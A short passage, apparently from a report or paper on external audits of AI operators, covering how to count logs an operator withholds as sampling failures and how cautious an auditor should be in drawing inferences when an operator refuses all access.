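4. Count any log that an operator fails to produce as a failure, and do not replace it with another. One such failure among the 59 raises the limit from about 5% to about 8%.

Sampling does not help with r, whose operator withholds every log. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite ISA 705 as a precedent. But under that standard, the auditor modifies the opinion and may reconsider the risk of fraud, but does not presume that the missing records would show wrongdoing. The auditor should be similarly cautious about r's operator, who may never have agreed to share a log.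 The report should state what the auditor asked for and what reason the operator gave for refusing.
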